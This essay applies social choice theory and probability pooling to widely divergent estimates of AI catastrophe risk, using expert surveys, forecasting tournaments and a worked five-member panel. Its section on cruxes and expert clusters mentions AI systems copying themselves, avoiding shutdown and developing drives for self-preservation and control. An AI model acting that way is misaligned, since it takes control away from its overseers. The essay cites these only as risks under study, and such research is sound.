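# Decision procedures for turning divergent AI risk estimates into a legitimate collective choice

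## What is being decided, and what would a procedure have to combine?

A collective decision procedure is a rule or institution that turns the views of several people into one decision. Elections are the most familiar example, and others include averaging rules, expert committees, negotiations and citizens' panels. Powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is a difficult subject for all of them. Informed people put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe anywhere from near zero to near certainty, yet a decision to build, delay or forbid such a system binds everyone, whatever they think of the risk.

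Most of the relevant theory predates AI. Social choice theory studies how groups combine their members' votes, preferences and judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France and credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with giving it its general form in the twentieth century. A narrower literature, dating from at least the 1960s, studies pooling, which means merging several people's probabilities into one. Political philosophers have argued for much longer about what gives people any obligation to follow a decision they reject.

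In its simplest form, the choice is whether to proceed with a powerful AI system that may reduce other dangers, such as disease or war, but may itself cause a catastrophe. Declining also carries risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (roughly, AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he notes, some 170,000 people go on dying every day, and other new technologies bring risks of their own. But unlike a patient who consents to his own surgery, one group would be consenting on behalf of everybody, including people who think the developers are incompetent.

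The choice is also a current one. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke of risks for humanity in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* and said, "We need to slow down."

### Credence, odds and expected utility

A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) begins with three imaginary epidemiologists who have studied the spread of polio and disagree about whether it will be eradicated by 2030. Anya is 20% sure that it will, Bon 60% and Carys 70%. A person's credences in a claim and its denial add up to 100%, so Anya is 80% sure that polio will not be eradicated by then.

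Odds express the same information as a ratio, the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its denial. For Anya that is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds recovers the probability: 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. The conversion is useful when risks are small. Credences of 0.1% and 1% look nearly identical on a scale from 0 to 100, but as odds they are 1 to 999 and 1 to 99, about a tenfold difference, which is large when the risk is of catastrophe.

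Utility is a number that measures how much a person values an outcome. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so only comparisons between gaps are meaningful. If someone assigns a utility of 0 to declining the system, +10 to a successful launch and −90 to a catastrophe, then the catastrophe is nine times as far below declining as success is above it.

Expected utility puts credence and utility together: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. With the numbers just given and a credence *p* in catastrophe, the expected utility of proceeding is

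(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × (−90) = 10 − 100*p*.

At a credence of 5%, proceeding has an expected utility of +5, compared with 0 for declining. At 20% it falls to −10, and the break-even point is 10%. More generally, if success is worth a gain *G* over declining and catastrophe a loss *L*, proceeding has the higher expected utility when *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). Whether a rational person must always choose by expected utility is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) covers four challenges to the theory, including aversion to risk and evidence too poor to support any precise probability. Expected utility theory remains the shared framework for the debate, partly because it separates beliefs from values.

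That separation matters because the values column alone can move the threshold a long way. Bostrom's simplest model counts only the remaining years of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and he supposes that with it, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the ceiling would fall to one third. These figures show how much danger would be worth accepting on one view of what counts, which leaves out future generations, and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. In a comment under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,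 Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) start from a different economic account of value and reach a different conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for the faster growth that fully automated labour could bring. With a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner would give up a lot to reduce the risk, and may prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk cannot be eliminated. This result reverses only if the utility people get from greater abundance has no upper limit. Two people could therefore agree exactly on the probability of catastrophe and still want opposite things.

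### Beliefs, preferences and votes

A procedure needs to specify whether it combines beliefs, preferences or votes. Beliefs about the risk are answers to a factual question, and later events will provide evidence about how accurate they were. Preferences over the options mix those beliefs with values. A vote is a response the ballot allows, usually yes or no, and it may express a belief, a preference or a tactical calculation.

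Much information is lost between the first and the last. Two people might both vote against proceeding for different reasons. One has the utilities used above, and so a threshold of 10%, but thinks the risk is 30%. The other thinks the risk is only 2% but considers catastrophe 99 times as bad as success is good, so her threshold is 1%. Evidence that convinced everyone the risk was 2% would turn the first into a supporter but wouldn't change the second's vote. A count of the votes against doesn't show which objections more safety research might answer and which it probably would not.

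Real decisions also have more than two options, including waiting. In Bostrom's fuller model, the risk falls as safety work advances, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best delay depends on how high the risk starts and how fast it falls. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is zero or a single-digit number of years. It is much longer when the initial risk is very high and safety work advances slowly, and in the extreme case, never launching is best under the model. A group weighing delay would thus need its members' beliefs about the pace of safety research, which a single probability of catastrophe doesn't capture. It would also need members to rank the options instead of voting yes or no, because two people who both prefer waiting may disagree about whether to proceed or never launch if waiting is no longer possible.

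The same beliefs can produce different outcomes depending on which judgments a procedure collects. Legal scholars noticed this in jury trials and called it the doctrinal paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces to Kornhauser and Sager in 1986. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and he broke it. The first juror accepts both points, the second accepts only the contract and the third accepts only the breach. Each point has a two-to-one majority, yet two of the three jurors, consistent with their own beliefs, vote that he is not liable. The court must choose between following the majority on the facts and following the majority on the verdict. An AI panel asked separately whether the risk is low and whether the benefits are real could face the same conflict.

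### Accuracy and legitimacy

Procedures also differ in what they are meant to do well. When a panel judges whether a technology is safe, its answer should ideally match the facts. The standard for probabilities is looser, because whether or not a catastrophe happens, the outcome doesn't show whether a group's estimate of 5% was right. But some estimates reflect the evidence better than others, and an accurate procedure tends to produce the better ones.

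A decision is legitimate, in the normative sense used here, if it gives even those who disagree with it reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with the descriptive sense that the sociologist Max Weber made influential, in which a regime is legitimate if people believe it is. A poll can show whether people believe this, but it cannot by itself show that the losing side has good reason to accept the decision. Philosophers disagree about what would supply such a reason.

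A decision can be legitimate without resting on a correct estimate of the risk, and the reverse is also possible. A laboratory that correctly judged its system to be harmless and released it in secret would have given outsiders no reason to accept its right to decide. Voters in a fair referendum could badly misjudge the risk. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes the same tension in averaging opinions. More competent members should count for more if the aim is a well-founded estimate, but equal weight looks more appropriate if the aim is to represent the group fairly. The paper also separates consensus, where members adopt the group's opinion, from compromise, where they keep their own opinions and use the group's figure only when acting for the group. Compromise is much less demanding, because someone who puts the risk at 60% can keep that estimate and still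 accept a decision based on a lower one.

Both standards appear in public argument about AI, usually under other names. The October 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would keep a ban on superintelligence in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in". The first condition concerns getting the risk right, while the second is closer to legitimacy, though in Weber's sense, since buy-in is a fact about what people think. Amodei and the journalist Garrison Lovely both appeal to legitimacy but disagree about whether the industry meets that standard. Amodei says that his essays constantly stress the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception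 of Democracy* and objects that nobody voted for the project of building machines to replace people.

### Capture and manipulation

Two failures can spoil a procedure on either standard, and people often confuse them. The first is manipulation, in which someone reports something they do not believe to move the group's result toward their own view. For example, the plain average of the epidemiologists' credences is (20 + 60 + 70) / 3 = 50%. Suppose a health ministry will cut its polio budget if the average is 50% or higher. Anya, who expects polio to persist, can prevent the cut by reporting 0% instead of 20%, which lowers the average to about 43%.

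Capture means that a few participants at one extreme determine the group's result, whether or not they are sincere. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty technologically advanced nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that this would be a mistake, but the twentieth honestly estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone. Every party in their model wants only the common good and is as likely to underestimate an initiative's value as to overestimate it, but the most favourable estimate determines the outcome because any one party can act alone. Where any one party can block an initiative, the least favourable estimate determines the outcome.

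A rough test for capture is to change the extreme member's report while holding the others fixed, then change the others while holding that member's fixed. If the decision responds only to the extreme member's report, that member has captured it. Dictatorship is the limiting case, and nobody can manipulate it, because the dictator gets what he wants by telling the truth and the others cannot affect the outcome whatever they report. A procedure that rewards honesty can therefore still be captured. The member who captures a decision may also be right. If the twentieth nation was right about the sulphates, capture produced the better decision, but the other nineteen would still have had grounds to complain about how it was made.

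### A panel of five

As an example, an imaginary panel of five people must decide together whether to proceed with a particular AI system. Each person estimates how likely the system is, if the panel proceeds, to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

| Member | Credence in catastrophe | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 |
| B | 1% | 1 to 99 |
| C | 5% | 1 to 19 |
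| D | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| E | 60% | 3 to 2 |

The group will proceed only if the agreed risk is below 10%. The five credences and the threshold are illustrative, though real opinion is at least as spread out as these credences. A 10% threshold is the break-even point for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good. No law or theory singles it out, and a member with other values would want a different threshold. For now, all five members accept 10% and report what they believe, so they disagree only about the risk. E's credence is 600 times A's, and E's odds are about 1,500 times A's.

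## How far apart are the estimates, and does debate narrow the gap?

The newest large set of estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to collect monthly forecasts about AI. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts of world events.

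In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The survey (Wave 9, 19 May to 10 June 2026) defined a catastrophe as a disaster directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Rapid progress means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant.

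The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports the experts' median forecasts without assuming any scenario, alongside forecasts by four leading AI models. The last two rows of the table come from a 2022 tournament that used nearly the same definition.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
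| LEAP experts, 2026, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

AI experts' estimates fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, but the two projects recruited different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

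Disagreement about the speed of AI progress can explain at most a fivefold gap in risk estimates on the median expert's figures for 2100, which put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Ignoring the scenarios in between, someone who accepted those figures and was 90% sure of slow progress would put the risk at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, while someone 90% sure of rapid progress would put it at 9.2%. Public estimates cover a far wider range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

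Warnings from researchers worried about AI risk have become more urgent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). P(doom) is the informal name for such an estimate. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

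The disagreement is much smaller for lesser harms. Wave 9 also covered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters, who had been less worried than the experts about catastrophe in 2022, were slightly more pessimistic here. Much of the dispute seems to be about whether a bad event could grow into a vastly worse one. Some Wave 9 forecasters wrote that they expected earlier, smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before 10% of humanity could die.

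### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had informed people debate their disagreements about existential risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to humanity's survival. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed teams. They could earn money for forecasting and for persuading others. The outcomes of long-run questions, which extended to 2100, would be known too late to determine payments, so on those questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

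After the debate, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction here meant a human population below 5,000. The organisers reported that few participants, even the most active ones, changed their minds.

The spread within each group is just as much of a problem for anyone hoping to defer to "the experts". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The top of that range is 48 times the bottom, whereas the two groups' medians differ by a factor of about eight. Even if everyone agreed that the AI experts should decide, they would still have to agree on which experts to follow.

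The participants may have failed to converge because the debate was too shallow. They had dozens of questions to answer, on nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and some may never have engaged with the best arguments on the other side.

### Eight weeks of argument about one question

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project tested that explanation through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which took place in April and May 2023. A version of the report appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, whom the project found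 through the wider effective altruism community and staff at its funder, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Over eight weeks, sceptical and concerned participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

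| Median estimate, existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. This modest change is weak evidence that debate narrows the gap, since many participants did not credit their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys.

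The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by about 2030 whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. A coherent forecaster can never expect evidence to shift her own view in a particular direction, but someone who predicts the evidence differently can expect it to shift her view. In an invented example, a worried forecaster at 25% thinks an alarming test result by 2030 is as likely as not. She would rise to 30% if it came and fall to 20% if it didn't, so on average she expects to stay at 25%. A sceptic who gives the alarming result only a 10% chance expects her to end up, on average, at 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 20% = 21%. For a crux to be good, the two sides must therefore predict its answer differently now, and the answer must also move at least one of them a long way.

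Few questions were good cruxes, meaning ones whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. The median pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and answering one of the best near-term questions would close about 1.2 points, or 5%, of that gap. One of the strongest was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said real demonstrations would move them where theory had not, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a finding. But the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. Questions about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics' top questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power,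 so research that settled one group's doubts would often leave the other's views unchanged.

One of the more informative cruxes was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Deferring to them is sensible if they are well informed, but then the agreement of 11 people may be closer to one opinion than to 11 independent ones.

The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The median estimate of the chance that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. These effects included extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force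 shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The two sets of answers should be compared with caution, since the thousand-year question covers a wider set of harms as well as a longer period. The choice of question still matters to anyone designing a procedure, because the same panel would look deeply split about this century and close to agreement about the next thousand years. The timing of harm also matters when deciding whether to build or delay, because if the sceptics are right, there may be centuries in which to notice trouble and respond.

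The study included only 22 people, selected for their disagreement, so it cannot show how far apart experts in general are. But it is fairly good evidence that time, effort and mutual understanding are not enough to bring opposed groups together.

### What separates the camps

Some of the difference came from how the two groups reasoned. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, driving less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader commenting on the institute's summary suggested that this trust may come with the position, because anyone predicting a break with history has to argue from something other than history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

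Field looked for similar divisions in a survey of 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those in the first cluster also wanted more powerful AI sooner, so people's views of the risk tended to match their policy preferences.

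Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the scepticism. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

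The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only around ten respondents were safety researchers. Field also gave participants one of four short readings, ranging from a vivid warning to an ordinary news story, and found no significant effect from any of them. It is harder to attribute the views of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration to unfamiliarity, because they understood the arguments and still rejected them.

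### How the wording changes the answer

All these comparisons assume that a stated probability is a reasonably stable measure of what someone believes, an assumption that can fail badly for the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people about the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, in survey work it published with the tournament in 2023. The median was 5% when people answered as a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X". The two versions also showed different example probabilities, so either the format or the examples could have caused the difference.

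It seems more likely that many respondents had no definite number in mind and built one from cues in the question than that they held two such different views of the future. People asked for a percentage tend to answer in whole numbers, and even 1% is a large chance of extinction.

Experts are more used to probabilities, but how a question is presented may still affect their answers. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%, and critics have wondered whether this pulled the experts' answers towards that figure. In a formal procedure, whoever writes the question could have more influence on the result than a member of the panel.

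### Should the numbers inform policy at all?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not use these probabilities. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it privately. But they think a government must justify restrictions to the people burdened by them, and shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

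A forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic by citing similar past cases, a theory or a good track record. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past closely resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory predicts how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which people might trust if it came with a good track record.

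Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't help much with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good, except that she never goes below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that, under one common scoring method, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to reveal who was better. That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, tens of thousands would be enough, but that is still far more than are available. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament's participants, it had 38 resolved questions, on which experts and superforecasters did about equally well.

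Ezra Karger, the lead author of the tournament report, argues for forecasting in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) on the grounds that decision-makers rely on implicit forecasts anyway. This is hard to avoid, because a government that allows a potentially catastrophic system is acting as if the risk were below its break-even point. Refusing to name a number leaves that assumption in place and makes it harder to challenge. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Hickman, who then worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let people hold forecasters to account for their predictions about AI progress and can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions.

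Karger's point gives good reason to think governments need estimates, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is good enough to justify a law. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification also applies to permitting AI development as well as restricting it, since permission exposes people to a danger they may reasonably believe is serious. If reasonable disagreement rules out using an estimate of 20% to justify restriction, it isn't obvious why an estimate of 0.12% should justify going ahead.

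Harford has a different worry, that even an accurate forecast can leave out what decision-makers need to know. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes, the company's product, or in laptops and game consoles. A P(doom) has the same limitation. Two people who both estimate 10% may want different laws because one fears a misused weapon and the other fears a system that escapes control.

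How much precision a decision needs depends on where the threshold for acceptable risk lies. Suppose a single choice settled the whole risk up to 2100. The tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe, 12% and 2.13%, fall on opposite sides of a 10% threshold, so the two groups would disagree about what to do. If both groups' values put the threshold at 1%, both would refuse to proceed, even though their estimates differ almost sixfold. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides' estimates of 20% and 0.12% fall on opposite sides of both thresholds, so a group that has to act on a single probability needs some rule for combining them.

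## What does each way of averaging do to the most extreme estimates?

The panel of five has credences of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and will proceed only if the agreed risk is below 10%. The plain average is 17.2% and the median is 5%, so the same members, with the same beliefs and values, would decline if they used the average and proceed if they used the median.

### The rules

A linear pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities:

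*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the plain average.

For a yes/no question, a geometric pool takes the geometric mean of the members' odds:

*O* = the *n*th root of (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ).

The pooled probability is *O* / (1 + *O*). For the panel, *O* is 0.0457, which gives 4.4%. If the members have unequal weights, the method raises each member's odds to the power of their weight and multiplies the results, without taking a root. With more than two outcomes, it takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The method is also called logarithmic pooling because it averages the logarithms of the odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence.

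The median is the middle estimate. A trimmed mean drops the same number of estimates from each end and averages the rest, which for the panel means averaging 1%, 5% and 20%. An extremised pool moves a pooled figure further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1. A group can also report the range from its lowest estimate to its highest instead of a single number.

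The table shows each rule's result for the original panel, and then for a panel in which one member has changed their estimate.

| Rule | Original panel | E says 99% | A says one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 17.2% | 25.0% | 17.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric pool | 4.4% | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| Extremised geometric pool (*d* = 1.5) | 1.0% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
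| Range | 0.1% to 60% | 0.1% to 99% | 0.0001% to 60% |

### Who can capture the result

In a linear pool of five equal members, nobody can move the result by more than 20 percentage points, but E can still capture the decision. E's 60% contributes 12 points, so the average would be above 10% even if the other four all said zero. If E said zero and the others kept their estimates, the average would fall to 5.2% and the panel would proceed. Anyone on a panel of five could capture the decision with an estimate of 50% or more. On a panel of more than ten, no single member could, because even an estimate of 100% would add less than 10 points.

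The geometric pool has no such limit, and an extreme estimate at either end can dominate it. If four members put the risk at 60% and A put it at one in a million, the geometric pool would be 8.0% and the panel would proceed, whereas the linear pool would be 48%. An extreme pessimist has the same power in principle, since an estimate of 99.3% from E would raise the original panel's geometric pool to 10.2%. In practice, very low estimates may be the greater problem. Yampolskiy's 99% is odds of 99 to 1, while LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero could mean odds of one to a million or one to a trillion.

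The geometric pool multiplies the members' odds, so a single estimate of exactly zero makes the result 0%, even if the other four members say 99%. If one member said zero and another said 100%, the formula would give no answer. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by defining the geometric pool only for people who give every possible outcome some probability. Analysts with real survey data often replace zeros with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. If A said zero and the analyst changed it to 1%, the pool would be 6.8%, higher than the 4.4% it gives when A says 0.1%. Changing the zero to one in a million would give 1.1%.

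Neither change in the table affects the median or the trimmed mean. This protects the group from a reckless member, but it also discards any good reason E had for moving from 60% to 99%. The median also gives the middle member great power. If C moved from 5% to 12%, the median would too, and the panel would decline.

A range keeps the disagreement visible, but Elkin and Pettigrew warn that one extreme estimate can make it so wide, for example from 1% to 99%, that it is almost uninformative. The panel's range extends from below the 10% threshold to above it, so the group would still need a rule for acting on it.

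### Splitting the question

Theorists compare these rules by the axioms, or general requirements, that each one satisfies. One axiom, eventwise independence, requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List connect this to the democratic idea that members' opinions on an issue should determine the group's opinion on it. The axiom also prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the result by adding or removing questions.

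With more than two outcomes, the total risk given by the geometric pool can depend on how the question is divided. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 15%. One assigns 14% to misuse and 1% to loss of control, and the other does the reverse. If they are asked only whether a catastrophe will happen, their geometric pool is 15%. If they are asked about each cause separately, the geometric mean is 3.7% for each cause and 85% for no catastrophe. These add up to 92.5%, and rescaling them to 100% gives a total risk of 8.1%. With a 10% risk threshold, each person alone would refuse to proceed, but the group would go ahead if the question were split by cause. The linear pool gives 7.5% for each cause, so the total remains 15%.

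Only the linear pool has this consistency. Aczél and Wagner (in 1980) and McConway (in 1981) proved that a rule must be a linear pool if there are at least three possible outcomes, the rule satisfies eventwise independence, and the group gives zero probability to any event that every member gives zero. Dietrich and List note the drawback that each member must have the same weight on every event. If a panel gave a biologist more weight on engineered pandemics and an engineer more weight on loss of control, its probabilities might not add up to one.

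Elkin and Pettigrew report a related result in favour of linear pools. Linear pools are the only rules for which there is never an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. In the split question, another rule gives 8.1%, but both people would expect 15% to be more accurate.

### The timing of evidence

The geometric pool does better when new evidence arrives because it is externally Bayesian, meaning that the group gets the same answer whether its members update first and then pool, or pool first and then update the group's figure. To update by Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their odds by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

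Suppose the panel learns of a reassuring test result, and all five members agree that it is half as likely to come from a system that would cause a catastrophe as from one that would not. Each member should then halve their odds of catastrophe. If the panel had already averaged its estimates to 17.2%, halving the group's odds would lower its estimate to 9.4%, and the panel would proceed. If the members updated first, their average would be 11.4%, and the panel would decline. Dietrich and List point out that someone could exploit this by choosing when to disclose information. The geometric pool gives 2.2% in either order.

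No rule that produces a single set of probabilities can meet all four of the following requirements, as Elkin and Pettigrew explain:

- When all members give an event the same probability, the group adopts it.
- The group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.
- The rule is externally Bayesian.
- No member is a dictator, whose probabilities always become the group's.

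The first two requirements leave only linear pools, and by a theorem Madansky published in 1964, a linear pool is always externally Bayesian only if it has a dictator. The conflict doesn't arise for a yes/no question, because the proof needs at least three outcomes. The geometric pool then meets all four requirements, as long as nobody reports 0% or 100%. But the conflict arises again if the panel distinguishes misuse from loss of control, or a catastrophe in 2030 from one in 2090.

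Dietrich and List describe a second conflict. Apart from degenerate cases such as dictatorship, rules that satisfy eventwise independence can't always preserve members' agreement that two events are unrelated. Suppose two members agree that two events are unrelated, but one gives each event a 10% chance and the other gives each 50%. Their probabilities that both events happen are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. But their average for each event is 30%, so the probability of both would be 9% if the group treated the events as unrelated.

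Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the externally Bayesian requirement is always desirable, because new evidence also shows who predicted it better. E thought the reassuring result less likely than the others did, so perhaps E should count for less once that result arrives. If the panel rescales each member's weight in proportion to the probability that member gave the evidence, the linear pool comes to 9.4% whether the panel pools or updates first. The panel could also report the whole set of its members' probabilities, which satisfies every axiom on Elkin and Pettigrew's list but leaves the group without a single number to compare with its threshold.

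### When the group knows more than its members

On a yes/no question, every ordinary average falls between the lowest and highest estimates, which is sometimes a mistake. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug's right dose and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. The agreement should probably make the doctor more confident, but an average would be below 97%.

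For Dietrich and List, the choice of method depends on whether the members' evidence is shared or private. Averaging makes sense if everyone is interpreting the same evidence. If each person started from the same probability and then saw separate evidence, the group should combine all of that evidence by multiplying instead of averaging. The result then depends heavily on the starting probability. If the five panel members had all started at 50%, the combined risk would be about one in five million. If they had all started at 1%, it would be 95%, because A's estimate would be evidence against a catastrophe but those of C, D and E would be strong evidence for one.

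Extremising is a milder correction for the same problem. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier work showing that linear pools of yes/no forecasts are on average not extreme enough. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for a pool closely related to the geometric one, moving the result slightly towards the nearer extreme is more likely to help than to harm. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) formally justifies extremising, but for forecasts of quantities rather than probabilities.

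The case for extremising AI risk estimates is weak because much of the evidence is public and experts may defer to one another. The result also depends on the starting point, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which one is right. With *d* = 1.5, pushing the panel's geometric pool away from 50% gives 1.0%, while pushing it away from 1% gives 8.9%.

### How the rules perform on ordinary questions

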